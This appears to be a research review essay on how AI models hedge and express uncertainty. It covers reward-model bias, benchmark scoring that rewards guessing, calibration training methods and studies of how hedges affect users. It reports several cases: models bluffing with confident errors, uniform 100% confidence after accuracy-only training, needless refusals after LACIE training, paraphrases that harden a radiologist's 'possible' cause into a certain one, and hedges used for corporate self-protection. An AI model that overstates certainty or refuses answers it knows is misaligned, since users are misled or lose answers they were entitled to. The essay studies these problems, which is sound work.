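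Yona and colleagues propose that we stop treating every error as equally bad. They define a hallucination as a confident error, and suggest that models answer but express their uncertainty faithfully. Suppose an assistant makes a hundred diagnoses, each with 60% confidence, and 60 are right. If it declines to answer, users lose all 60 correct diagnoses. If it states every diagnosis without a hedge, users get 40 confident errors. If it says "It's probably the battery", users get the 60 correct diagnoses and a warning about the other 40. Yona and colleagues think this is achievable because the model only has to report its own uncertainty and doesn't need to know which 60 are right.

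Part of the gain comes from the new definition, though. The 40 diagnoses are still wrong, and a user who buys a battery because of one has still wasted the money. Hedging leaves the user to work out which answers are right. That works well if they can easily test the battery first, but less well if they can't check the answer at all.

Faithful hedging also does nothing about errors the model makes consistently. Yona and colleagues call these honest mistakes and say that only better knowledge can remove them. Such mistakes may be common. If intrinsic confidence means agreement between repeated answers, faithful hedging would have made DeepSeek sound sure of four of its nine errors in Meyer and colleagues' test.

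Yona and colleagues argue that work on hedging shouldn't distract from making models more accurate, because companies already have strong reasons to improve accuracy and the two efforts complement each other. They add that even if users prefer decisive answers, an assistant can flag a single doubtful date or line of code without hedging everything around it. Others hold that models do represent the truth internally and that researchers just need better probes, but Yona and colleagues doubt that such a representation covers every obscure fact. Cacioli's results partly support both sides, since the best probe was far better than the model's own percentages, but its AUROC of 0.84 was still within the usual range.

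A numerical confidence level doesn't show why an assistant is unsure. The assistant may be unsure whether a recall covers a user's product because it doesn't know the recall's terms or because the user hasn't named the model. In the second case, asking "Which model do you have?" is more useful than saying "The recall might cover it."

Hedging may still be necessary when an assistant can look up the recall online. Yona and colleagues argue that the assistant first has to recognize that it needs to search, and then decide how far to trust what it finds if that conflicts with what it already believed. Low confidence could prompt a search, but *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* found that confidence is a poor guide to false presuppositions, so the assistant might never check whether there was a recall.

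## How training and instructions shape hedging

An assistant's wording comes largely from two stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a large amount of writing. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant, often by reinforcement learning. The model generates answers, each answer gets a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If "It's the battery" regularly scores higher than "It's probably the battery", the model will learn to drop "probably", regardless of how confident it actually is.

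Some errors are unavoidable after pretraining, because facts such as birthdays follow no pattern that a model could learn. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) predicts that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, the pretrained model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The model could still learn to say that it doesn't know, so the puzzle is why post-training so often fails to teach it this.

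### Raters and exams

In post-training, developers commonly have people compare pairs of answers. They then train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer, and use its scores as the reward. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested a publicly available reward model on differently worded replies to questions about the capitals of various countries. Plain replies scored 4.03 on average, replies with phrases like "I'm certain" scored 0.82, and hedged replies scored −1.86.

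Zhou and colleagues found a similar but much smaller bias in the human ratings used to train that reward model. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the texts that raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts, so the raters seem to have disliked hedging but not to have particularly liked expressions of certainty. In both model families the researchers examined, GPT-3 and Llama 2, the early versions hedged more often than they expressed certainty, and the versions trained on human feedback did the reverse.

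The ratings alone are weak evidence. People often hedge when they know less, so raters may have rejected some hedged texts for being wrong or unhelpful rather than for hedging. The reward-model test is more convincing because it varied only the wording, but it covered only one reward model. All of these systems date from 2023 or earlier.

DeVilling (2025) goes further in *The Polite Liar*, arguing that human-feedback training rewards the impression of reliability and so produces what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, speech made without concern for whether it is true. For example, a model with no access to shipping records may tell a user that a package should arrive in three to five business days. But DeVilling overstates the case in holding that truth plays no part in the reward. Raters notice many errors, and Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that training on human preferences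 reduces conspiracy theories and common misconceptions in models' answers. The argument is stronger for claims that raters can't check, because a confident guess then looks the same to them as a known fact.

The second pressure comes from the benchmarks developers use to compare models. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a chance *p* of being right scores *p* points on average, while declining scores none, so a model does better by guessing even when *p* is 0.01. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, though its marking guide might still rank an admission of ignorance below a fair answer containing an invented fact. They argue that adding a few tests for hallucination won't help much while the main tests reward guessing.

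They propose announcing a confidence threshold *t* with each question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A model that answers then expects

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

points, which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer costs nine points, and a model that is 80% sure of the battery expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 9, or −1. It does better to say that it doesn't know. With a threshold of 0.5, a wrong answer costs one point, and the same model should answer. Announcing the threshold matters because otherwise the best policy depends on a penalty that the model has to guess.

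This explains bluffing better than it explains missing hedges. A test that checks only whether the answer names the right part gives "It's probably the battery" and "It's the battery" the same mark, so it does nothing to teach a model when "probably" is appropriate.

### Too much caution, and what developers ask for

Developers can also make the opposite mistake and reward too much hedging. If they deducted a point for every confident error and nothing for a needless hedge, a model could get a perfect score by adding "might" to every claim. The model would rarely mislead users with a firm statement, but it wouldn't help them decide which diagnosis to test first.

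OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents describing how their models should behave, and both documents treat excessive caution as a fault. OpenAI's *Model Spec*, in its 2025 versions, ranks a confident right answer best, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Its rule of thumb is that the model should mention uncertainty when it would, or should, affect what the user does.

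When a model should hedge depends on how far apart the outcomes are in value, not just on their ranking. Suppose a confident right answer is worth 4 points, a hedged right answer 3, declining to answer 0, a hedged wrong answer −1 and a confident wrong answer −4. If *p* is the chance of being right, a confident answer is worth 8*p* − 4 on average and a hedged one 4*p* − 1. The model should therefore decline when *p* is below 25%, hedge between 25% and 75%, and answer confidently above 75%. If a confident wrong answer loses 10 points instead of 4, the upper threshold rises to 90%. That threshold could reasonably be higher when a wrong diagnosis might lead someone to ignore a swollen battery than when it might lead them to buy a battery they don't need.

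In the January 2026 version of its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to have calibrated uncertainty based on evidence and reasoning, and to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. Anthropic also criticizes needless caveats and answers that are deliberately vague to avoid controversy.

Following either document would usually lead to the same wording, but the assessment of that wording can differ once the answer is known to be right or wrong. Suppose a model is 60% confident, says "It's probably the battery", and turns out to be right. This is only the second-best outcome on OpenAI's ranking, but it fully meets Anthropic's standard because the wording matched the model's confidence. A reward based directly on OpenAI's ranking would need answers marked right or wrong, while one based on the second half of Anthropic's standard would need a measure of the model's own confidence.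 The training methods researchers have proposed divide in much the same way.

### Why honesty can pay

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have a model give an answer and a percentage, and subtract a penalty based on the Brier score from the usual point for a right answer:

reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

Here *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and *q* is the stated confidence. A right answer earns 1 − (1 − *q*)², and a wrong one earns −*q*². If the answer has a chance *p* of being right, the expected reward is

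*p* × [1 − (1 − *q*)²] − (1 − *p*) × *q*²

Multiplying this out leaves 2*pq* − *q*², which can be rewritten as

*p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

The second term is never negative, so the model does best by making it zero, which means stating *q* = *p*. The expected reward is then *p*², which increases with *p*, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

For example, suppose the battery has a 60% chance of being at fault and the charger 30%. Answering "the battery" with 60% confidence scores 0.36 on average. The same answer scores 0.20 with 100% confidence and 0.27 with 30%. Answering "the charger" with 30% confidence, which matches its actual chance, scores 0.09.

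Without the point for being right, the model could get a perfect score by always being wrong and admitting it. With the Brier penalty alone, an honest answer of "the battery" would score −0.24 on average, while an absurd answer given with 0% confidence would score 0. Damani and colleagues warn that earlier methods, which rewarded calibration alone, could be exploited this way. Replacing the squared penalty with a logarithmic one brings the problem back, even with the point for being right. The honest battery answer would then score about −0.07 on average, and the absurd one would still score 0.

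The researchers tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They trained it on questions from HotpotQA with accompanying paragraphs, after removing some of the paragraphs needed to answer. They then tested it on six other question sets, including trivia, mathematics and science.

| | Starting model | Rewarded for right answers only | Rewarded for calibration too |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: accuracy | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
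| HotpotQA: ECE | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| HotpotQA: AUROC | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Other sets: accuracy | 53.3% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Other sets: ECE | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Other sets: AUROC | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.68 |

In the middle column, the model appears to have stated 100% confidence in every answer, because its ECE equals its error rate and its AUROC is 0.50. Training that rewarded only right answers had made its stated confidence useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

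The calibration reward fixed this almost completely on HotpotQA, with very little loss of accuracy. On the other sets it halved the error to 0.21, which is still large. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers across attempts at the same question, as if it were 80% sure of the battery on one attempt and 70% sure of the charger on the next.

It also wrote longer answers, averaging 249 tokens (words or pieces of words) on HotpotQA, compared with 92 for the model rewarded only for right answers, because it discussed its uncertainty before giving a percentage. Telling it to skip the discussion reduced the average to 113 tokens and raised the ECE to 0.09. Asking the model rewarded only for right answers to analyze its uncertainty in the same way lowered its ECE only slightly, from 0.37 to 0.34.

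### A model has to try low confidence to learn it

The derivation shows which percentage is best, but not that a model will learn to state it. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained a newer model, Qwen3-8B, with the same reward. During training, the model became less overconfident on average (its ECE fell), but it got no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones (its AUROC did not improve).

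Wang and colleagues trace this to how the models stated confidence before the training. Qwen3-8B and two other models initially gave a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their answers to a set of mathematics problems. In reinforcement learning, a model learns only from the outputs it produces, so if it almost never states 30% confidence, training can almost never reward it for doing so, even where 30% would have scored well. Wang and colleagues prove a version of this for a simplified model, in which the pressure to change how often it states a given percentage is proportional to how often it already does so.

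The habit showed when the trained model took a harder mathematics test. Its accuracy fell by 39.1%, but its average confidence fell by only 9.7%. Damani and colleagues did see AUROC rise, perhaps because they started from a model with no post-training, whose confidence percentages may have been less fixed.

Wang and colleagues' remedy is to teach the model a wider range of percentages before reinforcement learning begins. They collect 50 attempts at each question and give each attempt a target percentage. The target is halfway between the model's success rate on that question and 100% if the attempt was right, or 0% if it was wrong. If the model gets a question right 60% of the time, its right attempts get a target of 80% and its wrong ones 30%, so the average across all attempts is still 60%. They then select equal numbers of examples for each target, so that low percentages are as common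 as high ones. The model learns to copy the percentages from both right and wrong attempts, but the reasoning only from right ones.

With this preparation, five reinforcement-learning methods gave better calibration and discrimination across 16 benchmarks, while accuracy stayed similar. The benchmarks included general reasoning as well as the mathematics the models had trained on.

Cacioli learned a similar lesson from a failed experiment. Following a preregistered plan, Cacioli trained Gemma 3 4B to state its confidence as a percentage, based on how many of ten attempts at a question it had got right. To avoid teaching the model wrong answers, Cacioli kept only questions where its most common answer was right, which removed nearly all the examples of low confidence. AUROC fell from 0.55 to 0.51, and the model still stated near-maximum confidence almost every time.

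Putting the other questions back raised AUROC to 0.77. This second experiment was exploratory, and the model almost always gave one of two confidence levels. It gave 95% for about half of its answers, of which 77% were right, and 5% for nearly all the rest, of which 22% were right. Its accuracy on trivia also fell from 57.2% to 49.7%. Learning from wrong answers can't be the whole reason, because accuracy fell just as far in the first experiment, which used only right answers. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test the model had not been trained on, AUROC rose only from 0.54 to 0.62.

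### Rewarding what a reader learns

All these methods train a model to attach a percentage to a short answer, but an assistant's answer might be a paragraph with a dozen claims, worded with different degrees of confidence. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines a model as linguistically calibrated if someone who reads its text can then make calibrated forecasts about related questions, so the wording itself is not scored.

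The training has two steps. First, the model writes many paragraphs on the same topic, and a stronger model summarizes them, turning the frequency of each claim into a statement of confidence. If the battery is given as the cause of a fault in 60% of the paragraphs and the charger in 30%, the summary might read, "I estimate a 60% chance that it's the battery, though it could be the charger." Second, the original model learns to write such summaries directly.

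The second step is reinforcement learning. The model writes a paragraph, and a simulated reader uses it to divide 100% among the possible answers to a question. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the right answer. Suppose the true chances are 60% for the battery, 30% for the charger and 10% for the fan. A paragraph that leads the reader to these figures earns about −0.90 on average. One that leads the reader to 95%, 3% and 2% earns about −1.47, because its reward is very low whenever the battery is not at fault.

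A logarithmic penalty is safe here because the reader has to forecast the answer to a fixed question, and an absurd paragraph doesn't raise the probability the reader gives to the right answer. The penalty failed in Damani and colleagues' setting because the model chose which answer to be scored on, so it could pick one that was certainly wrong.

Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on trivia. People who read its text were much better calibrated than those who read text from a version rewarded only for accuracy, and at least as accurate. The same was true of simulated readers, for whom the improvement carried over to science and biomedical questions. Readers were about as well calibrated as they were with text from GPT-4, which has far more knowledge. However, readers were told to ignore what they already knew, so the experiments don't show how the text would affect someone with their own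 opinion.

The model also wrote better-calibrated biographies, though it had never trained on them. Part of its higher accuracy came from making vaguer claims. In a biography of the racing-car designer Rory Byrne, it gave percentages for the teams he had worked for and said it was uncertain whether he was born in Ireland or Scotland. Byrne was born in South Africa, so even this hedged claim wrongly implied that he was born in one of those two countries.

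*LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) uses a simpler listener that only accepts or rejects an answer. A model gives ten responses to each trivia question. The listener, another language model, sees each response with the answer itself blanked out, so it has to judge by the wording. Accepting a right answer and rejecting a wrong one score equally well. Rejecting a right answer scores worse, and accepting a wrong one scores worst. The model learns from pairs of its own responses to prefer the one with the better score.

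This training also rewards sounding authoritative and giving supporting details, because either makes a correct answer more acceptable. The trained model used more hedges and more details. It could also be rude. When asked which month Pearl Harbor was attacked, it answered "December", gave its confidence as 100% and explained, "Pearl Harbor. Duh."

Five people then judged answers from Mistral 7B before and after the training, leaving out questions whose answers they knew. They accepted 32 wrong answers from the original model and 17 from the trained one, a 47% drop, while the number of right answers they accepted barely changed, from 31 to 30. The result is promising, but the test was very small, with just under 80 answers judged from each version.

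The clearest drawback was that the model declined to answer more often after training. With the simulated listener, Mistral's rate of declining rose from 0.8% to 25.3%, and the share of right answers that the listener accepted fell from 0.76 to 0.55. The model often declined where it would have been wrong, but not always. For example, it had correctly named a hit single from a Diana Ross album before training, but afterwards it said that it wasn't familiar with her work. On a different set of questions, about common misconceptions, its truthfulness score rose from 0.27 to 0.55 and its informativeness score fell from 0.99 to 0.90.

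Some of this caution follows from how the method ranks outcomes. It scores a wrong answer that the listener rejects as highly as a right answer that the listener accepts, so it doesn't directly reward knowing the answer. OpenAI's ranking does, because it puts a hedged wrong answer below no answer. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues' ranking also puts a rejected right answer above an accepted wrong one, and they acknowledge that their ranking won't suit every use.

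### Changing the wording and keeping the answer

If a model already has a useful estimate of its own uncertainty, training it to report that estimate may be enough. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) collect a model's own answers to a question, add hedges that reflect how much the answers vary, and train the model on the result. They call this faithful uncertainty tuning. For example, a model might give the battery as the cause of a fault in 60% of its answers and the charger in 40%. After training, it should still give each answer at the same rate, but say "probably" when it answers "battery" and use a weaker hedge when it answers "charger".

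The method aims to leave the distribution of answers unchanged, which would avoid the loss of accuracy that Cacioli found. Eikema and colleagues report that it works across several models and sets of questions, and with numbers as well as words. But as with any faithful hedging, a model that consistently gives the same wrong answer will still sound certain. Methods that use answers marked right or wrong can at least teach the model to be less sure on such questions.

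The simplest approach is to ask models to hedge. Without special instructions, the models Liu and colleagues tested often wrote completely decisive answers even when their intrinsic confidence was very low. Asking them to express uncertainty raised their faithfulness score (cMFG) by up to 0.2, though hedging every answer could also produce an increase of that size. No wording was best for every model, and even with the best wording, the models often failed to match their hedges to their confidence.

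Tao and colleagues measured the effect on calibration and discrimination, which blanket hedging would affect differently. They compared ordinary prompts with prompts that told models to hedge when unsure, on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions:

| Model | ECE, ordinary prompt | ECE, told to hedge | AUROC, ordinary prompt | AUROC, told to hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
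| gpt-oss-120b | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.70 |

All three models improved on both measures. The higher AUROCs suggest that they didn't just hedge everything, although refusals counted as zero confidence and may explain part of the gain. Calibration errors remain large, especially for gpt-oss-120b. Tao and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to hedge and report further improvements in calibration and discrimination.

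Asking models to express uncertainty can backfire if the prompt also lets them express certainty. When Zhou and colleagues asked nine models from 2023 to indicate how certain they were, most used phrases like "I'm certain" more often than hedges, and 47% of the answers with these phrases of certainty were wrong.

A developer who can't retrain a model can also edit its answers before users see them. The method that Yeh and colleagues propose, retrieval-augmented linguistic calibration, first estimates how confident an answer will sound to readers. It then corrects the estimate with a formula called Platt scaling:

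μ′ = σ(*w* × logit(μ) + *b*)

Here μ is the average confidence readers would perceive and μ′ is the corrected value. The logit function converts a probability to a scale with no upper or lower limit, and σ converts it back. The developer chooses *w* and *b* to fit a set of answers already marked right or wrong. With *w* = 0.5 and *b* = −0.5, for example, an answer that sounds 90% confident gets a corrected value of about 65%. The system looks up hedges that convey roughly that much confidence, and a language model rewrites the answer using them. "It's almost certainly the battery" might become "It's probably the battery".

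On three sets of questions and five open models, this improved calibration by up to 58% and Yeh and colleagues' own measure, Faithfulness Divergence, by up to 66%. These best results come from questions of the same kind as those used to fit the correction. An assistant that is overconfident about laptops and underconfident about leases would need a different correction for each. The ratings of how confident each hedge sounds also come from language models rather than human readers, whose interpretations can differ.

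The formula normally keeps answers in the same order of confidence, so it can't separate right answers from wrong ones that sound equally confident. Yeh and colleagues' system can instead start from token probabilities or from agreement between repeated answers, which may differ even when the wording doesn't. But generating repeated answers takes more model calls, on top of the extra one for rewriting.

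## How hedged answers change what users believe

Changing "It's almost certainly the battery" to "It's probably the battery" helps only if users then believe the diagnosis less firmly. Researchers have measured this by asking people how likely an AI's answer is to be right, or how sure they are of a claim before and after the AI comments on it. Hedges lower belief, but a longer or more detailed answer can raise it again.

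### How accurate users think an answer is

Steyvers and colleagues showed 301 people 40 questions each, with a model's answer and explanation, and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was right. 122 people read default explanations, which the models wrote without instructions about confidence. The other 179 read explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", in one of three lengths. The default wording is more realistic, because assistants still rarely hedge. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of models' wrong answers contained no hedge.

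People who read the default explanations overestimated the accuracy of all three models and could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Their ratings improved when the wording matched the model's own confidence:

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE: model's confidence | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| ECE: users, default wording | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| ECE: users, matched wording | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
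| AUROC: model's confidence | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| AUROC: users, default wording | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| AUROC: users, matched wording | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

Some of the overestimation may come from the choice of questions. The researchers wanted to cover the whole range of model confidence, so they included many hard questions. GPT-4o mini answered 85% of 5,000 trivia questions correctly, but only 63% of the 336 in the experiment. A participant who expected its usual accuracy would have overestimated it here. The selection can't explain the result for PaLM 2, which was about as accurate on the selected questions (50%) as on the full set (51%).

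The hedges had a strong effect on ratings. "I am not sure" led to lower ratings than "I am somewhat sure", which led to lower ratings than "I am sure". For each model, the data were more than 100 times as likely if these differences were real as if they weren't. But the reasons also got worse, because the researchers produced the least confident explanations by asking the models to explain why they were not sure. One such explanation, for a physics question, ended by endorsing a different option. In a follow-up with 81 people, the models instead rewrote their default explanations to sound either more confident or less confident. The results were similar, so the wording itself probably matters.

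The figures for matched wording come from a simulation. Participants saw the three wordings regardless of how confident the model was, and the researchers afterwards kept only the ratings where the wording matched the model's confidence. They also chose the cut-off points that gave the best scores on those same ratings. For GPT-3.5, the best rule used "I am not sure" for confidence up to 65%, "somewhat sure" from there to 75%, and "I am sure" above that. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, users' ECE for GPT-3.5 was 0.20 and their AUROC was 0.65, a smaller improvement than the table suggests.

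Matched wording didn't help participants answer the multiple-choice questions themselves, because they rarely knew enough to correct the model.

Longer explanations also raised users' confidence, which was highest with long explanations (a median of 115 words for GPT-3.5), lower with short ones (34 words), and lowest with only the answer and the hedge (9 words). Yet the extra text didn't help users spot errors. Their average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the hedge. It is reasonable to believe an answer more when it comes with reasons, but these models could produce reasons for wrong answers as easily as for right ones.

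### Shifting a belief and reversing it

Participants in that study mostly had no opinion of their own. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) studied how an AI changes opinions people already hold. In a preregistered experiment, 304 US adults each judged 12 factual claims and 12 opinions taken from Reddit. They rated each one on a slider from 0 (certainly false, or complete disagreement) to 100, but could not choose 50. They then read an AI's response and rated the statement again.

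A change in belief can be measured by its size and by whether the user reverses their stance. Suppose a user thinks there is a 30% chance that the battery is at fault, and the assistant says the battery is at fault. If the user moves to 45%, their belief has shifted 15 points towards the assistant's view, but they still think the battery is probably fine. If they move to 70%, their belief has shifted 40 points and they have reversed their stance.

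The responses were either brief, with one source and one fact, or detailed, with at least two sources, two facts and two statistics. They also came in three tones, which Wu and colleagues call low, medium and high confidence. Low-confidence responses included hedges such as "I'm not sure", medium-confidence ones were bare assertions, and high-confidence ones included emphatic phrases such as "Undoubtedly".

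| | Hedged | Bare assertion | Emphatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average shift towards the AI's view (points) | 10.6 | 15.6 | 13.2 |
| Moved away from the AI's view | 22.7% | 17.6% | 17.5% |
| Misread which side the AI took | 10.1% | 9.0% | 10.2% |
| Influence that users reported (0–100) | 56.7 | 63.1 | 61.9 |

On average, hedged answers shifted users' beliefs about a third less than bare assertions did. Most people moved between 0 and 25 points, but a smaller group reversed their stance and moved about 50. Bare assertions roughly doubled the odds of a reversal compared with hedged answers. Emphatic answers shifted beliefs more than hedged ones but didn't reliably cause more reversals. People whose initial belief was weak moved the most, and people moved more on factual claims than on opinions.

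Adding detail could make up for much of the effect of a hedge. Compared with a brief, hedged response, removing the hedge moved belief 5.8 points further, while keeping the hedge and adding detail moved it 3.7 points further. Adding detail multiplied the odds of a reversal by about 2.4, and removing the hedge multiplied them by about 2.1. So "It might be the battery", followed by two sources and some failure statistics, could change a user's mind about as often as a brief "It's the battery". That is fine if the sources are real and relevant. But the AI's factual claims in this experiment were always right, so the results don't show whether detailed support for a false claim would be equally persuasive.

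In Wu and colleagues' study, hedged responses made people more likely to move away from the AI's view. The paper's text gives a rate of 45.1% for emphatic responses, but its counts imply the 17.5% in the table. The paper suggests that hedged responses may have led people to misread which side the AI was on. The data don't support this, since misreading was about equally common in all three tones.

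Some of these people may have understood the hedge correctly, since a hedged answer can support a user's view and still give them a reason to be less sure of it. Suppose a user is 95% sure that the battery is at fault, and the assistant says, "I'm not sure, but it might be the battery." If the user trusts the assistant's judgment, they could sensibly drop to 80%. Wu and colleagues would count this as moving against the AI, because they record only which side the AI took, not how confident it sounded.

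### Why emphasis might backfire

The advantage of bare assertions over emphatic ones is uncertain. Wu and colleagues compared both with hedged responses, but not directly with each other. In their model, belief shifted 2.4 points further after bare assertions than after emphatic ones, a difference of about two standard errors, which is probably real but could easily fail to replicate. The emphatic responses may also have read less naturally, since a language model produced them by rewriting the bare ones.

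If the difference is real, one explanation is that a bare assertion already presents the speaker as knowing the answer, as van Elswyk argues. Adding "undoubtedly" to "It's the battery" then tells the user little more, and may make them wonder why the assistant needs to insist. Wu and colleagues similarly suggest that a strong tone provokes resistance. Alternatively, people may have learned to distrust confident speakers. Ulmer and colleagues cite research in which such speakers were persuasive at first but lost credibility when they turned out to be wrong. Participants in Wu and colleagues' experiment never learned whether the AI was right, so any such distrust must have come from earlier experience.

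This result is compatible with Steyvers and colleagues' finding that "I am sure" inspired more confidence than "I am somewhat sure", because their middle level was a hedge and Wu and colleagues' was not. Hedged answers were the least convincing in both experiments.

A third experiment also suggests that readers dislike extremes of confidence. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, wrote ten versions of a short text on artificial sweeteners, ranging from very hedged ("remains speculative") to absurdly assertive ("mathematical fact"). They passed each version through a chain of 100 AI agents, telling each agent to share the important parts with the next. The versions converged on a moderate level of confidence. People then read either original or final texts and rated how convincing they were on a seven-point scale. The final version scored higher than the original for both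 a hedged text (4.32 against 3.28) and an assertive one (4.15 against 3.62). Readers also thought the final versions' level of confidence was more appropriate.

But the agents had changed more than the tone, and phrases like "mathematical fact" would make almost any text less convincing. People who read the final texts were also no more willing to use artificial sweeteners, so finding a text convincing may not have changed what they intended to do.

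### Hedging for effect

Based on these experiments, a developer trying to make an assistant as persuasive as possible would have little reason to add hedges. It looks more effective to remove phrases like both "I'm not sure" and "undoubtedly", and to add sources and statistics.

Milder hedges might work differently in an argument. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) includes a guide for scoring how receptive a speaker is to other views. Phrases like "I think" and "in some cases" earn points, on the grounds that they reduce the other person's urge to argue. Wu and colleagues' hedges included "I cannot provide a definitive answer", which is closer to declining to answer. It would be useful if "I think it's the battery" made a stubborn user more willing to test the battery. But training an assistant to score well on such a guide would reward it for softening claims regardless of how confident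 it was in them.

A company might also want hedges for self-protection. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) added hedges to exactly the turns where an AI was wrong. People rated the AI's confidence 50 points lower, but their estimate of whether it was correct fell by only 17 points. The result comes from 36 wrong turns, but it shows that users can notice a hedge and still largely believe the claim. An assistant that put "might" in every answer could therefore keep much of its influence, and its developer could still say it had warned people.

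In either case, "probably" would no longer tell users how confident the assistant is.

### Whether the hedge survives

Users may forget an assistant's hedges, so that someone who reads "It's probably the battery" on Monday tells a friend on Friday that the battery has failed. There seems to be no published experiment on whether this happens. The closest evidence concerns human speakers. According to *Training LLMs to Recognize Hedges in Spontaneous Narratives* (2024), Liu and Fox Tree found in 2012 that listeners were more likely to remember details of a story if the speaker had hedged them, perhaps because the hedge made them pay more attention. But they were less likely to repeat those details to someone else. If the same holds for assistants, a user might remember the battery well but not mention it when describing the problem. The user might also remember the battery but forget that the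 diagnosis was uncertain.

There is slightly more evidence on whether assistants express less uncertainty as a conversation continues. Harshavardhan (2026), in *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models*, asked three models questions and followed each with four neutral prompts, such as "Can you elaborate on that in more detail?" Between the first and fifth answers, Claude Sonnet 4.6's average confidence fell by 3.2 percentage points, while GPT-5.2's rose by 0.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 0.1. Only Claude's fall was statistically significant, and it came mainly from open-ended questions.

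This is weak evidence that hedges last. Harshavardhan used only 15 questions per model, and confidence on the factual and technical ones was already between 98% and 100%, so it could hardly rise. The models also reported their confidence as numbers, and a model could keep reporting 60% while its wording changed from "probably the battery" to "the battery". Some of the calibration results look like scoring errors. For example, Gemini's expected calibration error fell from 0.327 to 0.005 when it answered the same questions again in new conversations, even though nothing carried over from the earlier ones.

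*Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) compares hints that contained useful information with placebo hints that didn't. The models' stated confidence was unstable and sometimes rose after a placebo, but it did not simply increase as a conversation went on.

Models often change how much certainty a text expresses when they rewrite it. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked five models to paraphrase or simplify sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports, or to turn them into news. Depending on the model, 30% to 49% of the outputs expressed a different degree of certainty from the original. Most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. In one case, a radiologist had listed lung disease as a possible explanation for a finding, and the paraphrase stated it as the cause.

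Repeated rewriting could make this worse. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased radiology sentences, 20% were more certain than the original after one round and 40% after five. Larger models still changed the certainty of many sentences. Telling models to preserve certainty made increases and decreases about equally common, but around 40% of the scientific rewrites still differed in certainty from their source. These rates are approximate, because a language model judged the changes and people often disagree about which of two sentences sounds more certain. The rates were much lower for whole documents, at 15% to 25% of claims in scientific abstracts and 2% to 5% of sentences in radiology reports.

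Some of the same researchers had earlier found that a model's own opinion of a claim affects how it interprets someone else's hedge. In this study, they found no meaningful link between a model's opinion of a claim and whether it made the claim sound more or less certain. They suggest that models may instead be imitating the conventions of a genre, such as the confident style of science news.

Ghafouri and Ferrara found that when AI agents relayed a news article, hedges were among the first things to disappear, often after a single step. The claims often survived without them, so a councilman's warning that costs were "likely to increase" could become a prediction that they would. The study tracked only two hedges, in one article and with one model, and it asked agents for "the important parts", which invites them to cut qualifications. An assistant's long-term memory can also drop hedges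 by storing a user's tentative remark as a settled fact, though *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) reports that this happens less when the system is instructed to keep the hedge.

None of these rewriting studies tested hedges in an assistant's own answers, but users often ask for rewrites of those answers too. Someone who reads "It's probably the battery" might ask the assistant to draft an email to a repair shop. If the assistant writes "The battery has failed", the shop may replace the battery without testing the charger.

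### Belief after one answer

Steyvers et al. and Wu et al. measured what people privately believed right after reading one answer. Participants could not reply, so no common ground could develop between them and the assistant. A user who moves a slider from 40 to 70 has not told the assistant anything, and the assistant has no later turn in which to treat the battery as the established cause.

By contrast, the chat logs that Biswas and Lin studied record what users wrote next but not what they believed. An experiment on common ground would need to ask users for their credence after each answer, and also record whether the user's next message and the assistant's reply still mentioned the charger as a possibility.

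## When hedging helps users tell right answers from wrong ones

An assistant's hedges help users tell right answers from wrong ones only if they appear mostly in the wrong answers. If hedges make users believe all of the assistant's answers less, users will accept fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones.

Suppose an assistant diagnoses 100 laptops and gets 80 right. It says "probably" in 15 of the 20 wrong diagnoses and only 4 of the 80 right ones, and states the rest without hedging. Then 79% of the hedged diagnoses are wrong (15/19), compared with 6% of the others (5/81). A user who rejects every hedged diagnosis avoids 15 mistakes and loses 4 correct diagnoses.

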